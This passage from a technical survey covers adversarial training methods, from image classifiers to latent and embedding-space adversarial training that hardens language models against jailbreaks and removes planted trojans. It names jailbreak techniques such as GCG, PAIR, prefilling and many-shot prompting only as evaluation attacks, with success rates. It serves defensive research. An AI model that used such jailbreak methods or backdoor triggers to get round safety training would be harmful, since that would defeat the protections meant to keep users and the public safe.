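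Suppose the contributions of wheels, car roof and cargo bed are (3, 4, 0) for cars and (3, 0, 4) for trucks. The cosine between the two classes is 9/25, or 0.36. If the network stopped using wheels, the contributions might become (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), and the cosine would be zero. The score for a whole network, class attribution similarity, is the sum of the positive cosines between different classes. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so a score of 25.6 means an average of about 0.28 per pair.

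The score rose and then fell during PGD training on CIFAR-10. Each column is for one perturbation budget in training, and each pair gives the score and the robust accuracy:

| Point in training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch 10 | 16.7, 36.9% | 15.6, 29.8% | 14.4, 23.8% |
| Best epoch | 25.6, 47.8% | 18.9, 38.7% | 17.5, 31.3% |
| Last epoch | 9.0, 42.5% | 8.7, 34.1% | 8.4, 28.1% |

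The late decline in robust accuracy is robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images gradually falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Wei and colleagues proposed that the network drops features shared between classes to lower its training loss further. For example, wheels raise the truck logit on an image of a car, which would make the loss harder to reduce once it is already low. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, on Tiny ImageNet and in a vision transformer, a different type of network.

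They also analysed a simplified model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the attacker can change each by ε. They proved that training stops using the shared features once ε passes some threshold, but keeps using the class-specific ones up to ε = μ/2.

The network drops shared features when ε reaches a threshold of (μ − σ/√π)/2. It can tell class 1 from class 2 by the feature that class 1 shares with class 3, and class 1 from class 3 by the feature that class 1 shares with class 2. The attacker targets whichever of the other two classes is easier to reach, so the loss depends on the weaker of the two shared features, which is on average σ/√π below μ. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the network drops shared features at ε = 0.36 and class-specific ones at ε = 0.5.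 Yet Wei and colleagues also proved that giving shared features more weight, up to the weight of the class-specific ones, makes the network more likely to withstand an attack. Softer labels raise the threshold. In their experiments, training with a teacher network's probabilities as labels largely prevented the late fall in the score.

For losses that relate classes, this suggests that pushing classes apart too strongly could remove useful features. If the nearest negative for a car is a truck, a network can lower its triplet loss by ignoring wheels. Wei and colleagues didn't test any batch-coupled loss, though, and Mao and colleagues' triplet-trained network is evidence against this, because it kept its lead over plain PGD training under AutoAttack. The triplet loss used a small margin, so it may have stopped pushing classes apart before the network lost the features they share.

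The score is also an unreliable guide to robustness. At a budget of 8/255, the score fell between epoch 10 and the last epoch, while robust accuracy rose by 5.6 points. So a loss designed to raise the score might not make the network more robust.

### Several attacks on each image

Training can also use relations among samples to decide which ones deserve an update. This can save a great deal of computation, as *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (2023) found with ACL. It pre-trained on a selected tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, then trained a linear layer for STL-10, another collection of pictures in ten classes. The last four columns give accuracy under AutoAttack's four kinds of attack, run separately:

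| Images used in pre-training | Hours | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 42.8 | 29.70 | 25.55 | 24.60 | 28.61 |
| Random tenth | 8.3 | 27.29 | 23.70 | 22.69 | 26.39 |
| Selected tenth | 9.3 | 29.10 | 26.77 | 25.62 | 29.15 |

The selected tenth of the images matched or slightly beat the full set on three of the four attacks and took less than a quarter of the time. A random tenth lost about two points of accuracy, so most of the time saved came from using fewer images, and selection recovered the lost accuracy.

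*Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) makes m copies of every image in the batch, gives each copy a different starting perturbation, attacks them all in parallel, and then chooses which attacked copies to train on.

The starting perturbations come from Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small number of points evenly. With a budget of 8 and four copies, the method divides the range from −8 to 8 into four equal intervals. For each pixel value, it randomly assigns a different interval to each copy and draws a point from that interval. Two of the four points are therefore always negative and two positive, whereas four independent draws might all be positive. To save time, the method uses the same set of starting perturbations for every image in the batch.

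Wu and colleagues tried three selection rules:

- **Checkpoint:** for each image, keep the misclassified copy with the smallest maximum change to any pixel. If the network classifies every copy correctly, keep the one with the largest.
- **Greedy:** keep every misclassified copy and drop the rest, so an image may contribute several copies or none.
- **Balanced greedy:** apply the greedy rule to a pool that also includes the clean images.

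Despite its name, Batch-in-Batch attacks each image separately, and its selection rules use only copies of one image at a time. Different images affect one another only through the size of the final batch. If the loss is an average, as is usual, each copy gets twice as much weight when 100 copies are selected as when 200 are.

They added these rules to N-FGSM, the single-step method with strong noise and no clipping, and to ten-step PGD training. The results below are for WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, averaged over three random seeds. Each pair gives accuracy on clean images and under 50-step PGD:

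| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-FGSM | 77.15, 44.82 | 91.48, 42.03 | 48.75, 23.75 |
| N-FGSM, checkpoint | 79.22, 43.91 | 89.84, 42.56 | 49.02, 24.32 |
| N-FGSM, greedy | 76.09, 47.11 | 90.16, 55.37 | 51.66, 23.14 |
| N-FGSM, balanced greedy | 79.14, 46.72 | 94.37, 51.48 | 53.71, 21.39 |
| PGD-10 | 77.89, 46.33 | 92.58, 51.64 | 51.48, 25.23 |
| PGD-10, checkpoint | 78.61, 46.39 | 91.72, 50.78 | 50.47, 25.76 |
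| PGD-10, greedy | 76.56, 49.61 | 91.33, 59.38 | 50.31, 23.44 |
| PGD-10, balanced greedy | 77.54, 48.34 | 91.61, 60.08 | 52.03, 22.27 |

Greedy selection raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.3 points with N-FGSM and 3.3 points with PGD training. On SVHN the gains were 13.3 and 7.7 points, though the N-FGSM gain was only 6.9 points with a smaller network, PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 greedy selection slightly reduced robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-100 has too few images per class for the method to discard any safely.

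The checkpoint rule made little difference, perhaps because the copies barely differ in the distance it measures. An image has 3,072 pixel values, and after PGD at least one of them has almost certainly changed by the full budget. After N-FGSM, the largest change is nearly always close to its limit of 24 levels. The rule therefore chooses almost at random among the misclassified copies.

Spacing the starting points evenly contributed little. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, replacing them with independent random starts lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points for N-FGSM and 0.8 points for PGD training. The gain must come mainly from the extra copies, from dropping the ones that the network already classifies correctly, or from both. Training on all the copies without selection would separate the two effects, but the published comparisons don't include it.

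Four copies roughly doubled the time per update for N-FGSM with greedy selection. The increase was less than fourfold because the attacks run in parallel and the final batch shrinks as the network improves.

These gains need a stronger test. Wu and colleagues used PGD without AutoAttack and reported the best test-set accuracy that each network reached, which overstates the accuracy of every method. They also found that their networks were less confident in their predictions, and compared this to the effect of label smoothing. Greedy selection lowers confidence because a copy stops contributing as soon as the network classifies it correctly, even by a small margin. Feature scattering also produced networks with low confidence and high PGD accuracy, but they lost much of that accuracy under targeted attacks. Some evidence suggests that the error is smaller here, since single-step and multi-step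 attacks had similar success rates and the loss surfaces looked smooth, but nobody appears to have published targeted-attack results for these networks.

### Weights that depend on the other losses

Greedy selection gives each copy a weight of zero or one before averaging. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, instead gave every image in a batch of size B a continuous weight:

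w(i) = exp(−β · L(i)) / [ exp(−β · L(1)) + … + exp(−β · L(B)) ]

L(i) is the cross-entropy on the perturbed copy of image i, and β is a constant. The weights sum to one, and the update treats them as fixed while reducing the weighted sum of the losses. If another image's loss rises, its weight falls and the weight of image i rises, so the training loss is batch-coupled. Unlike triplet training with the nearest negative, this method gives the hardest examples less weight.

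The aim is also different from that of most adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a random perturbation fails to fool the network. They proved a lower bound on it, which simplifies to

probability of being fooled ≤ average loss under random perturbations / smallest loss at which the network is fooled

This is a form of Markov's inequality. A network is fooled only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss when it is fooled is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.1 therefore limits the probability of being fooled to about 14%. An average above 0.69 may make the bound uninformative.

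The training attack starts from a random image and takes 100 noisy gradient steps that increase the cross-entropy and reduce the squared distance to the original image. There is no fixed limit on that distance. In theory, the weights correct for the attack's bias towards harmful perturbations. With many perturbations of one image and β = 0.42, the correction would be complete, and the method would follow the same average gradient as training on random noise.

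The full correction is unsuitable for the working version, which uses one perturbation per image. It would weight different images against each other, and hard images would contribute almost nothing to the update. With β = 0.42, an image with a loss of 8 would get about 1/28 of the weight of an image with a loss of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues therefore set β to 0.001.

At that value, the weights are almost equal. The image with a loss of 8 gets only 0.8% less weight than the one with a loss of 0.1, and one image would get half the weight of another only if their losses differed by 693. Although the method is formally batch-coupled, in practice it is very close to an ordinary average.

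The table compares it with PGD training and with a version that uses the same attack but equal weights. PGD-20 and CW-20 use a budget of 8/255. The last column gives probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale, 0.2, estimated from 100 random perturbations per image. Some of these figures exceed the clean accuracy, so they presumably cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

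| Data set and network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 | Random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 44.94 | 77.03 |
| | Equal weights | 82.96 | 32.15 | 30.34 | 79.81 |
| | Full method | 82.44 | 32.53 | 30.51 | 80.62 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 76.49 | 46.54 | 44.33 | 79.98 |
| | Equal weights | 79.06 | 31.99 | 29.63 | 79.25 |
| | Full method | 78.26 | 31.94 | 29.91 | 82.19 |
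| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 54.50 | 22.48 | 21.18 | 46.90 |
| | Equal weights | 53.21 | 16.84 | 14.53 | 59.83 |
| | Full method | 53.54 | 17.50 | 14.87 | 59.78 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.55 | 24.04 | 22.00 | 58.99 |
| | Equal weights | 50.17 | 16.92 | 14.96 | 63.98 |
| | Full method | 49.95 | 17.26 | 15.98 | 67.12 |

The full method beat PGD training against random noise in all four settings, by 2 to 13 points, and beat the best other baseline by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Against deliberate PGD attacks, however, it scored 13 to 15 points lower than PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 points lower on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues called this a nominal decrease and said it agreed with their theory, since they had not trained for the worst case. For anyone who expects an attacker, the loss is large, and AutoAttack could only confirm or increase it in absolute accuracy.

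They considered the weights essential because removing them lowered the figures in the last column by about three points on both WRN-50-2 networks. The difference was 0.8 points on one ResNet-18 network and almost zero on the other. Weights that differ by less than one per cent seem unlikely to account for three points, and the tables do not report the spread between repeated runs, so chance is a plausible explanation.

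The difference was even larger when they added the same weights to FGSM training. With WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 0.00% without the weights and 42.63% with them. In the other three settings, FGSM training collapsed with or without the weights. Catastrophic overfitting can start at different times in different runs, so repeated runs with different seeds are needed to show that the weights prevent it.

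The method is also slow. One epoch on CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes on a single RTX 5090 graphics card, so the full 100 epochs would take nearly 12 hours.

### When averaging the loss weakens an attack

Even equal weights can affect an attack if their size depends on the batch. Standard software averages the loss over a batch, so the gradient for each image is 1/128 as large in a batch of 128 as it would be alone. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four ordinary ImageNet networks with batches of 1 to 128 images. Larger batches made the attacks weaker. In the worst case, PGD with an L2 budget fooled InceptionV3 on 94.54% of the images when attacking them one at a time, but on only 85.47% in batches of 128. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the effect.

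This is surprising because the formulas for these attacks should cancel any common factor. An attack with a per-pixel budget uses only the gradient's sign, which dividing by 128 does not change. A gradient of (0.64, −1.28) becomes (0.005, −0.01), and both have signs (+1, −1). An L2 attack divides the gradient by its own length, which also cancels the factor.

The explanation must therefore lie in the arithmetic or the code. Redgrave and Crum blamed vanishing gradients, and very small numbers can round to zero and lose their sign. In 16-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so dividing by 128 rounds every entry below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to zero. But averaging also weakened the attacks when they tested 32-bit arithmetic, which can represent far smaller numbers.

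Another possible cause is the small minimum that some programs set for the gradient's length to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose this minimum is 10⁻⁶ and an image's gradient has length 10⁻⁵. If the image is attacked alone, it moves by a full step. In a batch of 128, averaging the losses shrinks its gradient to length 7.8 × 10⁻⁸, and dividing by 10⁻⁶ gives only 8% of a step. This would explain why L2 attacks suffered much more than sign-based ones and why summing the losses helped, but Redgrave and Crum did not examine it.

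Most methods here take the gradient's sign in 32-bit arithmetic, so averaging should rarely matter if the attack objective has a single term. It does matter when only one of two terms is averaged. In NuAT's attack, for example, averaging the cross-entropy over 64 images but not the nuclear norm would make the norm's relative weight 64 times as large. Taking the sign would not cancel that, because the combined gradient would point in a different direction.

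## Perturbing hidden features instead of inputs, 2019 to 2026

Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation directly to the output of a hidden layer. Feature scattering and LAFEAT change only the input image, although feature scattering measures distances between logits and LAFEAT takes gradients from inner layers. Researchers first tried latent adversarial training on image classifiers, and since 2024 they have used it to make language models harder to trick into harmful answers.

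Split the network at the chosen layer into a lower part f, which computes the features, and an upper part g, which turns them into an output. The objective is then

min over θ of E [ max over d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + d), y) ]

Each example has its own d and its own loss term, so this is a per-sample loss. The attack computes f(x) once, and every later step runs only through g. If the layer is three quarters of the way up and computation is spread evenly through the network, ten attack steps take about as much computation as 2.5 steps on the pixels, plus one forward pass through f.

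### Features that no input produces

A perturbed feature vector may not match any possible input. Suppose a layer computes two features from one pixel p, p and −p, and the next layer adds them. The sum is always zero, so no change to the image can affect it. A latent attack can still raise both features by 0.1, which makes the sum 0.2, and the network then trains against a weakness that no image can exploit. A latent attack also misses any permitted change to the pixels that moves the features by more than ε.

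The perturbation budget is also harder to set for features than for pixels, because pixels all share one scale and features don't. The network can enlarge its features during training until a perturbation of fixed size has little effect, as Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014.

### Image classifiers

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues used an ordinary pixel attack to set ε, the limit on the latent perturbation. They ran PGD on the pixels, recorded the largest change in any feature for each image, and made ε proportional to the average of these changes. If the network makes its features ten times larger, ε also grows tenfold, which removes the advantage of enlarging them.

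This rule allows the latent attack to reach features that no image could produce. For example, if a pixel attack changes three features by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the constant of proportionality is 1, the latent attack can change all three by 0.9.

Kumari and colleagues started from a PGD-trained network and fine-tuned it for one to five epochs. Each update attacked the pixels and, separately, one hidden layer, then reduced a weighted sum of the two losses. Because it kept the pixel attack, this version needed more computation per update than PGD training. They compared it with further PGD training and with a version that added Gaussian noise to the hidden layer. Each pair gives accuracy on clean images and under 100-step PGD:

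| Data set | More PGD training | Noise in the hidden layer | Latent attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.27, 46.19 | 87.31, 46.41 | 87.80, 53.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.38, 22.21 | 60.27, 21.86 | 60.94, 26.41 |
| SVHN | 91.88, 53.52 | 92.45, 53.96 | 91.65, 59.97 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 91.83, 16.04 | 91.59, 17.32 | 89.86, 20.11 |
| MNIST | 98.40, 92.92 | 98.28, 92.16 | 98.38, 93.31 |

The gain was four to seven points on every data set except MNIST, where accuracy was already high. Random noise produced almost none of this gain, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. On CIFAR-10, the latent-trained network also did better than the PGD-trained one under black-box attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking. But the white-box scores come from PGD attacks, which overstated the robustness of several other defences, and the table uses the best-performing layer for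 each data set.

The choice of which layer to attack may not matter much. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose as the attacked layer moved deeper and fell again near the output, but picking one of four layers at random for each update still gave 53.50% robust accuracy. The number of steps mattered more, as a single FGSM step in the hidden layer gave only 48.83%.

Another of their experiments relates to the problem of impossible features. They first found a harmful perturbation of a hidden layer, then searched for a pixel change that would reproduce it. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 47.46%, almost the same as ten-step PGD on the pixels (47.41%), although the hidden layers were easier to attack directly. Either the search for a pixel change often failed, or many of the harmful feature changes had no matching image.

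To speed up training, Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, perturbed the features at several layers along the sign of the loss gradient at each one, with a separate step size per layer. One backward pass yields all of these gradients.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues perturbed hidden features to protect networks from failures that developers had not foreseen. A latent attack can trigger such a failure without anyone finding the input that causes it, so they saw an advantage in features that no known input produces. They did not expect an attacker to reach the hidden layers.

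They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Latent training gave the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy. It improved the area under the curve of these combinations by 68% more than pixel training did. Most checkpoints saved during pixel training were more vulnerable to the new attacks than the network had been before that training.

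To keep the perturbed activations plausible, Casper and colleagues clipped them to the range of the unperturbed activations in the current batch. The limits on one example's attack therefore depend on the other examples, though the loss doesn't couple them. Casper and colleagues also tried adjusting the budget for each neuron's scale and found no clear benefit.

### An exact solution for kernel methods

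A kernel method maps each input to a fixed feature vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many entries, and predicts with a linear function of those features, ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. For this case, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, solved the feature attack exactly. With squared error and a feature budget of δ,

max over d with ‖d‖ ≤ δ of (y − ⟨w, φ(x) + d⟩)² = ( |y − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩| + δ‖w‖ )²

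The perturbation changes the prediction by ⟨w, d⟩, whose size is at most δ‖w‖. The attacker reaches this limit by pointing d along w or against it, whichever increases the error. Suppose the target is 3, the prediction is 2.5, ‖w‖ is 2 and δ is 0.1. The attack then increases the error from 0.5 to 0.7 and the squared error from 0.25 to 0.49. Finding the worst perturbation requires no gradient steps, and the training problem is convex. Ribeiro and colleagues solved it by fitting a series of weighted ridge regressions, which penalise large weights.

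The feature attack also gives an upper bound on the damage from an input attack. Any change to the input that moves φ(x) by at most δ is equivalent to one of the permitted perturbations d, so the worst d must do at least as much harm. For a linear kernel, φ(x) is just x and the two attacks are identical. For a Gaussian kernel, exp(−γr²), the features of two inputs at distance r are √(2 − 2·exp(−γr²)) apart. The bound therefore covers every input change up to

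r = √( (1/γ) · ln( 2/(2 − δ²) ) )

With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a distance of 0.07. The published table of kernels has δ instead of δ² in this formula, which would give 0.23, but an input change of that size moves the features by 0.32, more than three times the budget of 0.1.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on Abalone, a small data set for predicting the age of shellfish. The scores are R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. A negative score means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. The L2 attack limits the overall length of the input change to 0.1, and the L∞ attack limits the change to each input variable to 0.1.

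| Training | No attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge regression, no attack | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Input attack (L∞) | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Feature attack, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Training on feature attacks made the model more robust to input attacks than training on input attacks did. This is odd, since input attacks are what the test measures robustness against. Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that the feature version is easier to optimise. The input-trained model is a weak baseline, because it scored almost the same as plain ridge regression and its training probably failed to find good perturbations.

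These results do not apply to deep networks, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not intend the framework for them. The closed form requires a prediction that is linear in the features, but the layers above a hidden layer are usually nonlinear. The bound also requires a fixed feature map, but a network's lower layers change during training, so the same δ covers different inputs after each update.

A bound of this kind would still hold for a deep network if the latent budget were large enough to contain the features of every permitted image. But that is hard to verify, and a budget that large may include many features that no image can produce. PGD also finds only a lower bound on the worst latent loss, so the loss it finds may not be an upper bound on the loss from a pixel attack.

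### Language models in 2026

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector called an embedding. An attacker can replace a token but cannot change it slightly, so gradient steps do not apply directly to text. The attacker usually wants a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model answer a harmful request it has been trained to refuse. Searching for jailbreaks during training takes a lot of computation. Perturbing the embeddings or deeper activations takes far less, because gradient steps work on them.

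Targeted latent adversarial training (2024) is now a common baseline. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) compares its own method with this one and with two later latent methods, ReFAT (2025) and DAT (2026), on resistance to attacks, compliance with borderline requests and general ability. The last two measures are needed because a model that refuses every request would also resist every jailbreak.

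Researchers have not agreed on a standard number of steps or perturbation limit. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses latent training as a comparison, runs 16 PGD steps with an L2 limit of 6 at the embeddings and three deeper layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) trains three models not to leak information, using eight steps with a limit of 2 at four layers, about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the way through the network. These limits are not directly comparable because activation scales differ between models and layers.

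Latent training has also needed a lot of data. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), earlier versions used 150,000 to 200,000 harmless examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones. The paper's alternative trains on 66 statements about personality traits. None of them mention harms, so every kind of harmful request is new to the model at test time.

### Attacks on embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested whether training on perturbed embeddings protects a model from harmful text. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmful answer and a fixed refusal. The attack takes ten signed gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely, and moves each token's embedding by a small fraction of the average embedding length, often 5% to 10%.

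Their first method, CAT, then updates the model with three losses. Under attack, the first makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves the model's answers in ordinary conversations. The first two losses have cut-offs, because without them the model tended to stop answering harmless requests.

The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model on the clean prompt. Let h be the increase in the refusal's log-probability minus the increase in the harmful answer's. The loss is

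(h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so training makes the refusal about 7.4 (e²) times more likely relative to the harmful answer than it was originally. The loss rises again when h goes above 2, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

CAPO and CAT needed far less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searches for harmful text during training. R2D2 took about 166 million forward and backward passes, CAPO 553,000 (roughly 300 times fewer) and CAT 234,000 (roughly 700 times fewer). On one A100 graphics card, an R2D2 update took 1,568 seconds and a CAT update 3.2 seconds, though R2D2's batches were four times as large. At those rates, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 871 hours and CAT's 780 updates 42 minutes.

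The next table gives results in per cent, except for MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. "Harmless" is the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. The last three columns give the success rates of three automated jailbreak methods on 40 harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
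| Gemma 2B | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| with CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| with CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| with CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| with CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| with CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
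| with CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

(The original table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the training settings identify it as CAT.)

Training on embeddings clearly protected models against text attacks too, but unevenly. CAT did nothing against PAIR on Phi-3-Mini and little on Mistral. Xhonneux and colleagues described Phi-3-Mini with CAPO as fully robust to the attacks they ran, but they tested only 40 requests, and finding no successes in so few is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. A further attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, succeeded on 17.5% of requests.

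The models also became somewhat less useful. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points, and Phi-3-Mini with CAT refused about a third of the harmless requests, while R2D2 refused more than half. Xhonneux and colleagues had phrased these requests like the harmful ones, as commands beginning with words such as "Tell me", and found that R2D2 often reacted to the phrasing. They concluded that their own models refused far less. But the difference was much smaller on 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, where Zephyr with CAT refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308.

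They also tried CAPO with a single attack step on Gemma. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, but general ability fell slightly more. This is promising for training speed, but the published results don't include a multi-step embedding attack on that model, the kind of test that exposes catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers.

### From embeddings to text

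It isn't obvious why training on embeddings should protect against text attacks. If two tokens have embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, the embeddings are 1.41 apart, which is 28 times a perturbation budget of 0.05. A perturbation within that budget can't turn one token into the other, and many jailbreaks also add new tokens. The argument for kernels holds only if the feature budget contains every real attack, so it can't explain the protection.

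The perturbations seem to matter, because when Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same training on Gemma without them, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and took this as evidence that embedding attacks can stand in for GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 matches a comparison of only four models, all versions of Gemma.

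*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why training on perturbed embeddings can protect against attacks on the original input. It studies linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind language models, as they learn from examples in the prompt. It derives a bound on the harm from such attacks that falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations in training grows. This supports the explanation, but linear transformers leave out much of what real models do. Based on the theory, the paper also adds a penalty to training and tests it on six language models and six jailbreak attacks.

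*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method, MixAT, that improves on CAT and CAPO by adding some text attacks during training, with a similar running time. Since the text attacks helped, embedding attacks probably don't cover everything that text attacks can do.

### Attacks on hidden activations

In their language experiments, Casper and colleagues planted trojans, which are trigger words that make the model produce nonsense, in Llama-2-7B-chat. They then fine-tuned the model on clean examples to see whether it would forget them. Their latent attacks perturbed the fourth of the model's 32 layers and were untargeted, meaning that they made the desired answer less likely without aiming for a particular bad one. Latent attacks removed the same trojans better than embedding attacks on one data set and worse on another. With some settings,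 latent attacks, embedding attacks and even random latent noise all made the trojans more persistent. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that results depend on the layer and that there is no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, switched to targeted attacks. For each harmful prompt, the attack looks for activations that make a specific harmful answer more likely, and training makes the model refuse despite them:

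- **Attack:** minimise over d the loss of g(f(x) + d) on the harmful answer
- **Training:** minimise over θ the loss of g(f(x) + d) on the refusal, while making the harmful answer less likely

The attack changes activations only at the prompt's tokens. It perturbs four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own L2 limit, which typically worked better than perturbing one. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried training with untargeted attacks, which defended about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

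They combined latent attacks with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B in per cent, with jailbreak success rates in the last four columns. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The many-shot attack combines a long list of examples with GCG.

| Training | MMLU | Harmless answered | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot |
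| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 63.8 | 100 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 61.3 | 99.8 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Training with the attacks cut every remaining success rate by about half or more, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and took nine times the computation of refusal training alone. The model still answered almost all harmless requests, even though Sheshadri and colleagues had chosen ones that resembled the harmful requests in style.

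This table can't show how much the hidden layers contributed, because it has no version with embedding attacks alone. The Llama-2 experiments did include one, and there the combination of embedding and hidden-layer attacks was the most robust on average for the same amount of computation.

R2D2 needed over 700 times as many forward and backward passes as the combined method, but about 36 times as many GPU hours. Counting passes ignores parallel processing, which helps R2D2 because it can test many candidate prompts at once. The same caution applies to the 300-fold figure for CAPO.

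Sheshadri and colleagues found it relatively difficult to jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand, but they succeeded with some prompts. The automatic grader may have overstated the success rates in the table. They estimated that, in some cases, most of the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks were false positives.

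## Robustness and cost under common settings, up to 2026

Counting network passes and measuring hours gave very different estimates of how much latent training saves for language models. The two measures mostly agree for image classifiers, which makes it easier to see where the savings of single-step training come from.

### Counting passes

The unit of compute here is one forward and one backward pass of a batch through the network. FGSM training takes two units per update, one for the attack and one for the weights, while PGD training with ten steps takes eleven.

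NuAT, which penalises the nuclear norm of a batch's logit changes, also has a single attack step but needs more than two units, about 3.2 on average. The attack takes one unit, and the weight update takes two because it runs forward and backward passes on both the clean and the perturbed images. In every other batch, the attack also needs the clean logits, which require an extra forward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much work as a forward one, so the extra pass adds about a third of a unit to those batches.

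Teymourian and colleagues listed NuAT as using four forward and two backward passes. This matches the count above, but the second backward pass covers two sets of images and so does double the work. Their list also understates the computation in some other methods. For example, it gives both MultiGrad and FGSM two forward and two backward passes, although each MultiGrad batch holds three copies of every image.

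Each feature scattering update takes one forward pass for the clean logits, one forward-backward pass for the attack and another for the update, or about 2.3 forward-backward passes in total. Its seven-step baseline takes eight, so feature scattering uses 71% less compute per update. But Zhang and Wang trained it for 200 epochs and the baseline for 100, so the whole run uses about 42% less.

The matrix calculations that couple the images add very little arithmetic. For a batch of 128 images and ten classes, computing the cosine distances takes about 164,000 multiplications and each round of Sinkhorn's algorithm about 33,000. Fifty rounds bring the total to 1.8 million, while a WideResNet-28-10 needs billions for a single image. The singular value decomposition of a 64-by-10 matrix takes even less arithmetic. Coupling adds substantial computation only when more images must pass through the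 network. In triplet training, for example, Mao and colleagues used a pool of 500 candidate negatives, ten times the size of the training batch.

### Measured hours

Sriramanan and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10. In the table, "measured units" are the time per epoch divided by 95 seconds, half the time of one epoch of random-start FGSM training. WA marks averaged weights, and H marks the hybrid that sometimes switches to two attack steps.

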